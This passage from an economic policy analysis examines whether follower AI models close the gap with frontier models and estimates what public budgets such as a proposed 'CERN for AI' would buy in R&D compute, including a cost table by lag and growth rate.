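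Measured gaps give the convergence argument little support so far. The average gap between open-weight models and the public frontier was 7 ECI points from 2023 to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. Mozilla's figure for September was 5, but a single low reading doesn't establish a trend. The followers also didn't keep their budgets constant, so these figures don't test the argument cleanly. Gundlach and colleagues looked for evidence on training budgets and found a constant or growing gap, though they had to use parameter count as a rough stand-in for compute. They also found that the best models at a fixed, low running cost were rapidly catching up with the best models overall, but this matters more to a country that uses other people's models than to one that trains its own.

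Results on individual tests fit the follow-up paper's prediction. GLM-5.2 has caught up with GPT-5.5 on the US government's mathematics problems, where both score near the maximum, but it is far behind on PortBench, where neither model does. The gap in mathematics would probably reappear if the evaluators chose harder problems.

Both papers also list cases in which convergence may fail or come late. The scaling law describes models that imitate human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from their own synthetic data, as the leading models increasingly do. The leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row, and in a contest, a tiny advantage can decide who wins. Fogelson and colleagues add that secret methods would slow convergence, but that it would still happen eventually if some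 progress is shared.

A funder choosing between the three goals can settle for a flat budget or a fixed capability for drafting and translation, where a better model eventually adds little. In a contest such as cyber defence, the lag behind the frontier still matters, however small the difference in average error becomes.

### What public budgets would buy

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that the EU's seven planned gigafactories would cost about €30 billion ($35 billion at $1.15 to the euro). The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the first three years of a "CERN for AI" would cost €30–35 billion ($35–40 billion). Anthropic has committed to spend about twice as much as either in a single year.

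The CERN for AI estimate can be compared directly with one laboratory's R&D budget, unlike the gigafactory money, which is mostly for buildings and chips that thousands of users will share. If staff and other costs add 40 to 70 percent to the cost of R&D compute, the estimated $35–40 billion leaves roughly $20–29 billion for compute over three years. The table shows what a follower's R&D compute would cost from 2027 to 2029, in billions of 2026 dollars.

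| Lag | g = 2.5 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92–124 | 290–390 |
| 6 months | 36–67 | 116–211 |
| 12 months | 6–19 | 18–61 |

The budget would cover a twelve-month lag if frontier growth slowed immediately to the pace of chip supply. At g = 4, it would cover that lag only if a is close to 10. It wouldn't cover a six-month lag in any of these cases unless distillation and careful engineering cut the compute the laboratory needs several-fold, as they may have done for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

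Competing at the frontier itself is even less affordable. Leicht roughly estimated that it would cost $500 billion over four years. OpenAI's R&D compute alone would cost about $255 billion from 2026 to 2029 at g = 2.5, but about $760 billion at g = 4.

The lag depends on when the money is spent as well as on the total. At g = 4, if the CERN for AI laboratory spent about $8 billion a year on R&D compute, it would be seven to ten months behind in 2027 and 13 to 20 months behind in 2029. To keep its lag constant, it would have to spend about two thirds of its three-year compute budget in the third year, and the fourth year would cost almost twice as much as the first three together.
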